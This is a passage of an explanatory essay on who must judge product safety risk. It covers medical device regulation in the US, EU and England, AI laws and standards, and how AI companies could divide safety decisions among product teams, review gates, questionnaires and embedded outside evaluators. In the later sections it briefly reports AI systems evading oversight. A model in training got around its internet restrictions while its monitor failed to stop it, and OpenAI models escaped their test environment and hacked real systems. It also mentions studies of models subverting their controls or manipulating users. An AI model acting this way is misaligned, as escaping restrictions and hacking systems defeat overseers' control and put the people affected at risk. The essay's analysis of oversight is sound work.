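Estimating the second probability requires clinical knowledge, because it depends on how often doctors prescribe the drug, whether their own records already show the allergy, and whether patients are well enough to mention it. A clinician won't know the figure by heart but will know what it depends on and where to look for data. If the engineer guesses 1 in 50,000, she will expect one reaction every 20 years and probably ship the tool as it is. If the true figure is 1 in 50, there will be 50 reactions a year, a thousand times her estimate, even if she tested the software perfectly.

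The team then looks for controls, starting with the design. The simplest is to stop using the model for allergies and have ordinary code copy the allergy field from the patient's record into the summary. If that reduces omissions to 1 in 100,000, there will be 50 omissions a year and, on average, one reaction every ten years. To confirm such a low rate, the engineer would need to check about 300,000 notes without finding an omission, which a program can do quickly.

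A control can have gaps or create new hazards, so the team must check it as well. A clinician might point out that hospital staff sometimes type an allergy into the free text and leave the field blank. Copying the field would not prevent those omissions. If they made up a tenth of the original omissions, another 250 a year would remain, and the expected number of reactions would be 0.6 rather than 0.1. The field may also contain "no known allergies" because nobody asked the patient.

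The company then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable for each hazard and for the product as a whole, weighing it against the benefits if necessary. Before release, it reviews whether the team carried out its plan and has a way to collect information from users.

Monitoring then has to be central, because no single hospital will see a pattern. With five reactions a year spread evenly over 150 hospitals, each hospital would see one about every 30 years. Omissions are a better early warning than reactions. If an update to the original tool doubled the omission rate, reactions would rise from 5 to 10 a year, and it could take a long time to tell that increase from bad luck. Omissions would rise from about 48 a week to 96, and an automatic comparison of notes and summaries would show that almost at once.

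### What American device makers must show

Since 2 February 2026, American device makers have worked under the Quality Management System Regulation. It adopts ISO 13485, an international standard for how device companies should organise their work so that their products are consistently safe and meet the rules. According to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, the regulation now specifically requires risk management.

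FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) states that ISO 14971 is not part of the regulation, although the agency says the standard may help companies understand ISO 13485. A company could therefore use a different method, but it must still identify, analyse, evaluate, control and monitor risks throughout a product's life, and update its risk documents when it learns of a danger it had not foreseen.

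The competence rule covers everyone whose work affects quality, including part-time staff, contractors and consultants. They must have the education, training, skills and experience to do that work competently, and the company must keep records of these. FDA also expects a company with a good quality system to find and correct poor training.

The word "appropriate" leaves most of the decision to the company, which might reasonably conclude that a software degree qualifies an engineer to build the summary tool. No clause requires her to know how allergies are recorded or to ask a clinician how often an omission causes a reaction. An inspector could object that nobody on the team was competent to make that estimate, but only after noticing the problem.

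The new regulation is less explicit about independent reviewers than the old one, which required each design review to include at least one person without direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485 instead calls for representatives of the functions concerned and "other specialist personnel". Several commenters on the draft noticed the omission. FDA replied that the new wording gives companies enough flexibility to balance their resources against the value of independent review, and that it expects a similar approach to design review in practice. A careful company will probably change nothing, but a company in a hurry can now invite only people who worked on the design, provided that the right functions and specialists are represented.

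In the FDA training slides *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, Tartal uses an example to show why the choice of reviewers matters. A company designs a portable device weighing about three pounds. During a review, the team realises that lifeguards and the Coast Guard will also use it at sea, along with other equipment. The device meets its specification, but it now also has to fit into an emergency bag and withstand conditions at sea.

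Tartal uses this example to distinguish verification, which checks that the company made the device correctly, from validation, which checks that it made the correct device. For the summary tool, verification would include testing that every recorded allergy appears. Validation would include watching doctors use the summaries to prescribe, which might show that they never scroll far enough to see the allergies.

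Two smaller provisions are relevant to the automated reviews that technology companies have begun to use. FDA has seen manufacturers recall devices because automatic readers missed label errors. Manufacturers may still use these readers, but a designated person must examine at least a representative sample of the labels they have checked.

Under the second provision, FDA inspectors can now see reports of management reviews and internal audits, which the old regulation exempted. Some manufacturers feared that their staff would write less complete reports. FDA answered that regulators elsewhere already see such records. This suggests that the system can still work when regulators have access, but not that staff write as frankly as they would without it.

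### Europe's person responsible for regulatory compliance

The European Union goes further and requires each manufacturer to have a named accountable person. Its Medical Device Regulation calls this the "person responsible for regulatory compliance". She can qualify with a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science plus a year's professional experience, or with four years' experience and no degree. In both cases the experience must be in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices. According to guidance by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2023), she must ensure that:

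- the company checks each device properly before releasing it;
- the technical documents are up to date;
- the company monitors devices after sale;
- it reports serious incidents to the authorities.

The regulation also forbids the manufacturer from disadvantaging the responsible person for doing the job properly. An engineer who delays a launch at a technology company usually has no such protection.

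However, the qualifications concern rules and procedures. A lawyer with a year in device regulation could hold the post at the company that makes the summary tool. She could make sure that a risk file exists and is signed, but she might not be able to tell whether 1 in 500 is a sensible estimate.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax these requirements. The proposal would remove the minimum qualifications and no longer require small and medium-sized companies to have someone "permanently and continuously available", according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. In March 2026 the law firm Simmons & Simmons expected adoption by that summer (*EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*).

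Small companies have the most to gain from the change, since a full-time compliance expert is a large expense for a ten-person firm. But they may also need the requirement most. Leveson and Turner warned in 1993 that small firms wrote much of the software for life-critical systems, and they thought these firms fit the profile of companies that resisted system safety or knew little about it.

The same proposal would let more medical software reach patients without an outside assessment. Most of this software now falls into a class that an independent body must assess. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) explains that much of it could move to the lowest class, where manufacturers assess their own products. Software for "serious" or "critical" situations would stay in the higher classes, but the firm thinks those words are too open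 to interpretation. If both changes pass, a company could classify its own app as low-risk, assess it without outside help and appoint a responsible person with no set qualifications.

### England's Clinical Safety Officer

Of these rules, only England's require a clinician in the role. Two standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it, each require a Clinical Safety Officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration. The officer reviews the risks and approves the clinical safety case, a set of documents presenting the argument and evidence that the product is safe enough.

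The two standards divide the work sensibly between the manufacturer and the hospital. The manufacturer of the summary tool knows how often its software omits an allergy, while a hospital knows whether its own staff record allergies in the free text, and so how much the copied field will miss. The manufacturer can write one safety case for all its customers, but each hospital has to write its own about how it will use the tool.

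Professional registration may also give the officer a reason to be careful. *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 Standards Part 1* (2025), by Safehand, a consultancy in the field, argues that requiring a registered clinician's approval brings "a very personal sense of jeopardy" and makes clinicians think hard about a risky product. But Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer* also stresses that the officer is not personally accountable for clinical safety, because that responsibility stays with top management. The two statements are compatible, since a clinician can worry about her reputation and licence while the organisation's leaders remain answerable for the decision to use the product.

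Oskrochi, a Clinical Safety Officer, and three colleagues write that training for the role typically takes 9 to 12 hours, much of it in online modules done alone (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*). In their experience, good officers understand the technology, have enough clinical experience to see how it will affect care, and are confident enough to challenge senior people during a purchase or a development sprint. Officers can learn the method in a 12-hour course, but they need years of earlier work to develop the clinical judgment.

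In a consultation that ran until 11 September 2026, NHS England asked whether the standards should still require a Clinical Safety Officer, and whether experienced people without a professional registration should be able to become one (*National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*). Dropping the registration requirement would make officers easier to find. An experienced safety engineer might also run the process better than a doctor with 12 hours of training, but would need to ask someone else how often an allergy missing from a record harms a patient.

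### Executives who can face prosecution

In the United States, executives of a device company can be personally liable. Breaking the quality rules makes a device "adulterated" under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and selling an adulterated product is a crime. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. Under the standard applied in that case, prosecutors do not have to prove that an executive intended the violation or even knew of it. They need only show that she had the authority to prevent or correct it and failed to do so, although she can defend herself by showing that she was powerless.

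Courts have applied the doctrine to executives of Synthes, which made bone implants. In 2011 four of them received prison sentences of five to nine months after the company tested a bone cement on spinal patients without authorisation.

This kind of liability reaches the people who set deadlines and budgets, whom most staff training doesn't reach. It gives an executive a reason to employ people who understand medicine and risk and to listen to them, though it doesn't require her to know anything about either subject. Fear of prosecution could lead a company to do better safety work, but it may also make executives reluctant to let anyone write down a doubt.

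| Rule | Who must act or answer | What that person must know |
|---|---|---|
| US quality regulation | Everyone whose work affects quality | Whatever is "appropriate" to the work |
| US criminal law | Executives with authority over the violation | Nothing specified |
| EU device regulation | The person responsible for regulatory compliance | Device regulation or quality management |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | The Clinical Safety Officer, with top management accountable | Clinical practice and risk management |

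### Do companies and hospitals follow the rules?

The best compliance data come from England, and they are poor. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, asking how many digital tools they used and how many had the required safety cases. Of these, 204 replied and 178 said how many tools they used, for a total of 14,747 deployments. The researchers counted a product once for every organisation using it, because each organisation needs its own assessment.

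Of the deployments with usable data, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither. In the median organisation, about a quarter of the tools were fully assured. Thirteen organisations reported that all their tools were fully assured, and the largest of these had 50 tools, so compliance is possible at a moderate scale.

These figures count the documents hospitals hold, so they may miss a safety case that a supplier wrote but the hospital never asked for or filed. One organisation said suppliers should provide the documents by default, but that it did not record them. But some organisations also seem to have left out tools that the standards cover, which would make compliance look better than it is if those tools were unassessed. One counted only its five core patient record systems, and the totals ranged from zero to more than a thousand.

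The study also doesn't measure the quality of the safety cases. Oskrochi and colleagues acknowledge that some are templates with minimal changes, much like the copied risk sections in model cards. Two of the four sell clinical safety services, so they would benefit if hospitals took the standards more seriously. 8fold Governance, another company in the field, agrees in *DCB0129/0160 compliance* that hospitals apply the standards inconsistently, but objects to the focus on the scale of non-compliance.

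One reason for the low figures may be that the standards have less legal force than people assume. NHS England says health organisations must "have regard to" the current versions, which is a weaker duty than compliance, though Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards legal requirements. Laws that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind both health organisations and their software suppliers. In 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025, participants wanted the requirements to stay mandatory and consistently said enforcement was too weak.

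### Is there evidence that the rules prevent harm?

No study appears to show that rules about staff competence reduce harm by themselves. The available evidence covers whole regulatory systems or the causes of failures, and none of it isolates the effect of what the responsible people knew.

FDA estimated that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. The estimate was a good reason to regulate design, but it was a judgment about what might have happened, made before the rules existed. It also covers the whole design process, from planning to testing, and competent staff are only one part of that process.

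Design and software were among the most frequent causes of recalls from 2003 to 2012, years after the design rules took effect. The rules may still have helped. If design faults caused 44 of 100 recalls before the rules and 30 of 60 afterwards, the number of recalls they caused would have fallen by about a third, even though their share rose from 44% to 50%. Devices also came to contain far more software over those years, which gave them more ways to fail.

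These figures end before most of today's AI-enabled devices existed. A count of AI recalls would help show what goes wrong with such devices, but like a list of harmful AI launches, it would leave out products that never failed and would not record who worked on any of the devices.

The strongest claim for the European rules is that the present regulations have improved safety and performance. An EU evaluation in 2024 and 2025 found this, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules on EU Medical and In Vitro*. But the regulations also changed the clinical evidence that manufacturers need and how outside bodies assess devices, so here too nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from having a qualified person in charge of compliance.

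Comparing the English tools that have safety cases with those that don't would also be misleading. A hospital short of time will probably assess its most dangerous systems first, such as the one doctors use to prescribe. Those systems might then have more incidents than the unassessed ones, even if the assessments prevented many. A fairer test would be to give Clinical Safety Officers longer training in a randomly chosen half of hospitals, then compare how many software faults each half caught before patients came to harm. If NHS England revises the standards, that would be a good time to run this test.

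Until someone runs such a test, the case for competence rules depends mostly on reasoning like that in the allergy example. An estimate that needs clinical knowledge will probably be bad if nobody on the team has any. That is a strong argument for involving a clinician, but a weaker one for requiring any particular qualification or length of training.

### The case against the rules

Manufacturers complain most about cost and delay. The EU evaluation partly supports them, because it found that compliance costs were high and often disproportionate. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission's proposal to amend the MDR* reports that some companies delayed products or withdrew them from the European market. Those delays and withdrawals can also harm patients. If the summary tool saves doctors enough time to prevent 20 serious errors a year, delaying it by a year to prevent five allergic reactions would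 do more harm than good.

That example depends on a slow procedure, because copying the allergy field takes an engineer a few days, not a year. Participants in the English focus groups wanted requirements that vary with the risk, which would reduce the cost for simple products without exempting dangerous ones. The American regulation also lets small manufacturers adapt their design reviews to their size. FDA expects its move to the international standard to save industry about $532 million a year after costs, mainly because companies no longer have to satisfy two similar sets of rules, a duplication that has nothing to do with safety.

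Critics also say that the rules produce paperwork instead of safety, and the English results give them some support. If 70% of deployments have no safety case and hospitals still function, perhaps the documents matter little. A council of Clinical Safety Officers made the related argument that the risk is probably lower for older software that has run for years without trouble.

Oskrochi and colleagues reply that software can do harm for years before anyone notices. From 2009 to 2016, an error in one supplier's version of QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease, gave wrong scores that affected at least 260,000 people. Faults in the national breast screening system affected 122,000 women over nine years. These cases are good evidence that a lack of reported problems doesn't prove a system safe. They support the standards less strongly, because the researchers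 don't show that a safety case would have revealed either fault. As with the surgical checklist, staff may complete the document without doing the thinking it requires.

The hardest objection to answer is that a company can often avoid the rules by describing its product differently. Device law generally depends on what the manufacturer intends a product to do. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is probably a medical device, but the same chatbot sold as a friendly companion probably isn't, even if thousands of depressed people use it in the same way. Strict device rules then give companies a reason to choose the second description, and the companies that word their claims most carefully may get the least scrutiny.

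The English standards close part of this gap because they cover software that provides information for health or social care, whether or not it is a medical device. The discharge summary tool would need a Clinical Safety Officer either way. But the standards apply to products that health and care organisations use, so they would not normally cover a chatbot that someone talks to at home. Even for the products they do cover, the focus groups found that the standards deal inadequately with AI.

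The memory feature is outside all of these rules for the same reason, although other laws, such as the EU AI Act, may cover parts of it. Its product manager has to make the same kind of estimate as the maker of the summary tool. Her engineers can measure how often the chatbot repeats a stored delusion, but only someone with clinical knowledge can judge how often that leads to harm, and no device regulation requires her to consult such a person.

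## How could an AI company divide decisions between product staff and specialists?

Laws and standards written for AI cover more products than device law does, but they mostly let the company choose who decides. They require a process, and sometimes competent people to run it, but don't specify who makes the final decision on a feature like chatbot memory.

### What AI laws and standards require

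The EU AI Act puts many of its duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores people's credit or marks pupils' work. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. It has to identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and predictable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A team that did this carefully for the memory feature would have a good chance of finding the problem with delusions.

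The provider also needs a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The provider may still make a product manager with no safety training responsible for a decision.

The Act is stricter about the people who oversee a system in use. An employer that uses software to rank applicants must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The authority requirement is welcome, since Meta's child safety staff had competence and training and still lost the argument. But the rule covers only the recruiter who checks the rankings, not the product manager who decided what the software would show the recruiter.

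These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. General chatbots are not on the high-risk list. A homework helper would probably be on it if it graded pupils to steer their learning, and probably not if it only answered questions. Adding grading, but not memory, could therefore bring the product under the risk management rules.

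A separate article on AI literacy applies to far more companies. The original version, which took effect in February 2025, required providers and users of AI systems to do their best to ensure that staff understand AI well enough for their work. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that governments only encourage companies to do this. No version sets a syllabus, an exam or a minimum number of hours, so an hour of training on how language models work could plausibly count.

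The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, gives better advice on staffing but is voluntary. It recommends that staff receive risk training and that executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. It also recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system, and that companies consult subject specialists where necessary. A company following this advice would consult a psychiatrist about the memory feature.

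ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is also voluntary, but a company can pay an outside body to certify its compliance. The standard requires top management to assign responsibilities, and the company to work out what competence people need, make sure they have it and keep evidence of it. As with the American device rules, the company decides what counts as competent.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the most capable models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The framework must include the internal governance they use to make sure they follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so a chatbot that worsened the delusions of 1,000 people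 one at a time would not qualify. The law's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product manager may not be covered.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers of similar size. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but did not specify what knowledge those people needed. New York later rewrote the law to follow California's more closely.

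| Rule | Who has the duty | Does it require a qualified individual? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, and the organisation using the system | Only to oversee the system in use |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | The organisation | No, but it recommends independent assessors |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | The organisation | Competent staff, as the company defines them |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No |
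| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already requires a company that processes sensitive data on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer with expert knowledge of the subject. The officer reports to the highest level of management, and the company may not tell her what to conclude or punish her for doing the job. A company whose chatbot remembers its users' illnesses would probably have to appoint one. The memory team could then ask an independent expert how long to store a belief, but would have no comparable expert to ask about what happens when the chatbot repeats it.

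### Letting trained teams decide

The cheapest arrangement is to train the product teams and let them decide. They know the feature best and are present for every choice, including the hundreds that are too small to review. A specialist who sees only the finished plan may never learn that the team considered and dropped a 30-day expiry date.

Dividing decisions between product staff and specialists works only if a short course teaches product managers enough. At best, it teaches them to recognise a hazard and escalate it, so the company still needs specialists who have time to answer them.

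Staff also have to recall the knowledge at the right moment, and participants in the password experiments often didn't. A company can deal with much of this problem by putting explicit instructions in its project templates.

The weakest assumption behind training product teams to make safety decisions is that a team will delay its own launch. Promotions often depend on shipping, and the team bears the whole burden of a delay while most of the benefit goes to users it will never meet. A company could reward people for finding hazards before release, but its leaders would have to accept fewer launches. If they do, trained teams are a reasonable choice for small, easily reversed changes. Otherwise, the training mainly makes staff aware of the precautions they are skipping.

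### Letting an independent gate decide

In the opposite design, a specialist who does not work for the product team reviews every project and can stop the release. This independence removes the conflict of interest. The specialist also sees many projects, so she may remember a similar feature that went wrong two years earlier.

A review gate depends on having the right specialist. Security engineers, child protection experts and psychiatrists know about different harms, and a gate staffed only by security engineers would have approved the memory feature as soon as the stored beliefs were encrypted. A company can keep a roster of experts, some of them part-time, but somebody still has to recognize when a project needs a psychiatrist.

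An approval gate may also weaken the product team's own judgment. For example, Peter, the product manager, trusted that all the other teams approving his product had dealt with responsibility. One remedy is to have the product team write the hazard analysis and a specialist check it, with the team failing the review if it writes nothing. This draws on the knowledge of the people who built the feature, but the reviewer then depends on what they thought to write down.

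Executives can overrule or bypass any safety check inside their own company. Mira Murati's testimony about a model that skipped OpenAI's safety board suggests that this could happen in practice. A review process can't prevent it but can make it visible, for example by requiring the executive to sign a statement of the risk and the reason for accepting it. Having to sign may also persuade an executive to accept a short delay instead.

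Having specialists review every project would also be expensive. If a company has 10,000 projects a year and each review takes a day, it needs about 45 full-time specialists. A large company can afford that many but may struggle to find them, and projects will have to wait whenever several teams want to launch at once.

### Sending only the risky projects to specialists

A self-assessment questionnaire like Meta's reduces the queue, because only projects that look risky go to a specialist.

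In a hypothetical example, 200 of the 10,000 projects are high-risk. The form catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | High-risk | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to specialists | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not sent | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The specialists now have 1,140 reviews, which is about a year's work for five people. Only one flagged project in seven is high-risk, so they will spend most of their time clearing harmless ones and may start approving projects without much thought.

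The form still makes good use of the specialists' time. Suppose a specialist recognises 90% of high-risk projects if she has a day for each, and 50% if she has an hour. If the five specialists review only the projects that the form flags, they recognise 144 of the 200 high-risk ones. If the company instead sent them all 10,000 projects, they would have about 55 minutes for each and would recognise 100. An independent gate is better than a questionnaire only if the company hires enough people to staff it.

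The 40 missed projects ship without specialist review. The company could look for them by auditing a random 5% of the 8,860 unflagged projects. This audit would take 443 reviews and find 2 of the 40 on average. There is about a 13% chance that it would find none, and a manager could easily mistake that result for proof that the form works.

The audit also gives a rough estimate of how many high-risk projects are missed. If it finds two, the total missed could plausibly be from 5 to about 145. Five years of similar results would narrow this range to roughly 20 to 75 a year, but the form and the products would have changed by then.

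Flagging more projects would find more of the dangerous ones than a random audit for the same effort. Suppose a more cautious form catches 95% of high-risk projects and wrongly flags 40% of the others. It sends 4,110 projects to specialists and misses 10 high-risk ones. Catching 30 more high-risk projects takes 2,970 extra reviews, or about 99 each, while the random audit needs about 220 for each one it finds. But the form can only cover hazards its writers know about. If nobody has thought of delusions, only a reviewer who reads projects the form has cleared is likely to discover them.

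The company can also choose which projects to audit. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged projects involve memory, teenagers or an agent's permissions, and 30 of the 40 missed ones are among them. Using the 443 audits on those 1,000 projects would find about 13 missed ones instead of two. The company should still keep some audits random, because the next kind of harm may come from a feature that nobody considers sensitive.

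### When teams are rewarded for shipping

This section has so far assumed that teams answer the form honestly. Teams that are rewarded for launching may understate the risk, even without lying. A team asked whether vulnerable people will use its feature can answer "not specifically", which is true of almost every feature.

Suppose this means the form catches 50% of high-risk projects, down from 80%. Teams with harmless projects also learn to word their answers carefully, so the form wrongly flags 5% of those projects, down from 10%.

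| | Honest answers | Understated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Projects sent to specialists | 1,140 | 590 |
| High-risk projects caught | 160 | 100 |
| High-risk projects missed | 40 | 100 |
| Share of flagged projects that are high-risk | 14% | 17% |
| Missed projects that a 5% audit finds, on average | 2 | 5 |

The number of dangerous projects that nobody has checked has more than doubled, although the process looks better from the specialists' side. They have half as many reviews, launches are faster, and a larger share of the flagged projects deserve attention. Of the figures in the table that a company could observe, only the audit result suggests that the process has become worse. It is weak evidence, because an audit would find five or more in about one year in twenty even if the teams were honest.

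A 5% audit rate also does little to deter teams. If specialist review takes three weeks, a team that avoids it by understating the risk saves three weeks and has a one in twenty chance of being audited. Considering time alone, the penalty would have to delay the team by 60 weeks to make honesty worthwhile, and few companies would impose that. This calculation leaves out conscience and professional pride, which reduce the temptation.

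Cutting the review from three weeks to three days would lower the necessary penalty to 12 weeks. An audit rate of 25% would have the same effect but would require about 1,800 more reviews a year. The company could also ask questions with checkable answers, such as "Does the feature store what users say about themselves?" and "Can a 14-year-old use it?" These are much harder to answer misleadingly than "Is the risk low?", and software can compare the answers with the code. Staff should also fill in the form again just before launch, since a project that was harmless in March may have a memory feature by June.

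With a form of this kind, the team reports facts and no longer has to judge the risk, because the people who wrote the rules have already decided which facts require a specialist. Most of the expertise then has to go into the form, so a psychiatrist's afternoon is probably better spent working on its questions than reviewing any one project.

### Robinson's case for working like a nuclear plant

These designs all depend on the company having specialists who know how to keep a dangerous product safe. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team in the autumn of 2026, doubts that AI companies have such specialists. Robinson spent three and a half years there, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

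In an October essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argues that OpenAI has succeeded by trial and error, releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. Robinson writes that this approach, which the company calls iterative deployment, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow with the systems' capabilities (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). If one of those failures could be catastrophic and irreversible, the company has to get things nearly right the first time.

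Robinson proposes that AI companies work as nuclear plants and airlines do, with redundant safeguards and careful planning, so that an inevitable human error "does not open a door to disaster" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). The line most relevant to staffing appears in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*: "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." Robinson describes former colleagues as smart and hard-working, so the complaint is about how the company operates and whom it hires.

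Robinson reportedly never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of aviation safety, nuclear safety or risk control in finance, which would strongly support this if true. The only source here is a Chinese-language summary of Robinson's essay, 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). One employee can't have met everyone, and OpenAI may have such people in other departments. But the claim raises a possibility that the three designs ignore, which is that their specialists may know a great deal about language models and little about safety engineering.

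If three safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million. But if a single configuration error can switch off all three, and such an error is present once in 1,000 attempts, the protection is about 1,000 times weaker than it looks. Safety engineers are trained partly to look for such shared causes. 爱范儿 describes a failure at OpenAI that they would recognise. A model in training got around its internet restrictions, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down as designed.

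### OpenAI's reply, and the case for gradual release

OpenAI answered that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin reports that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

There is evidence for the claim about holding back. In the same week, OpenAI's launch gate worked as intended when the company shelved an Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI had also slowed its work on frontier models in August (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI needs to hit pause*), but that came after its models had escaped their test environment and hacked real systems. The August pause fits Robinson's account at least as well as OpenAI's, since the company improved its safeguards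 in response to a failure.

The broader argument for gradual release is that some harms cannot be found any other way. Suppose a new system prompt produces a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 10,000. A test set of 200 conversations has a 98% chance of missing it. A release to 80,000 users, with one conversation each, would produce about eight dangerous replies, which the company could find if it looked. A release to 800 million users would produce about 80,000. A small first release still exposes some people to the harm, but it limits how many are affected before the company discovers the problem.

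Delay can also harm people. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the world will need powerful, aligned AI for defence, including protection against rogue agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness", so he and Robinson disagree partly about whether OpenAI meets a standard they both accept.

Aviation and nuclear power also learned from accidents and near misses. American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially since 1976, and American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. These industries differ from iterative deployment in that they require extensive evidence before operation and then investigate small failures as if they had been large ones. A company that releases gradually can start investigating small failures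 this way immediately. OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress before the spring of 2025, so until then it was releasing products without a count of how often that harm occurred.

The comparison has limits in the other direction too. Engineers understand how a reactor behaves and rarely change its design, whereas a chatbot may change every few weeks, and nobody can state precisely what counts as a safe reply to a person with delusions. Robinson seems to accept this, because the essay also calls for a new science of alignment before companies build much stronger models. A nuclear engineer would help with the alarm that should have been an automatic stop, but could not tell the memory team which beliefs the chatbot should forget.

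Aviation also shows that specialists and gates can fail under commercial pressure. Boeing had ample aviation expertise, and its employees carried out part of the 737 MAX's safety certification on the regulator's behalf. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

For ordinary product decisions, gradual release suits changes whose failures a company can detect quickly, keep small and undo. Planning matters more for other changes. A bad system prompt mostly belongs in the first group if someone is watching the replies. Memory is harder to classify, because the company can quickly delete a stored belief, but that doesn't help a user who has already gone a month without her medication because of it.

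### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have brought in outside expertise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was getting employee-like access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong and who hold no equity in the company they assess.

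OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Their access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" Sam Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

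None of the published scopes covers ordinary product changes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. METR's first report under its arrangement with Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI is speeding up AI research.

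The closest match is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Better tests for manipulation might reveal that a model encourages dependence. But the review covers tests of models, and the memory feature's risk also depends on what the product stores, for how long and about whom.

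It is also unclear how much the evaluators can change. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges wrote this before the access began, and an evaluator without a veto can still embarrass a company by publishing. However, while METR could share its main conclusions freely, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

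Evaluators with this kind of access could draw the random sample of unflagged projects that the questionnaire design needs, review it with a clinician and publish the number of high-risk projects they found. That figure would reveal no trade secrets, and the product teams would have no part in producing it.
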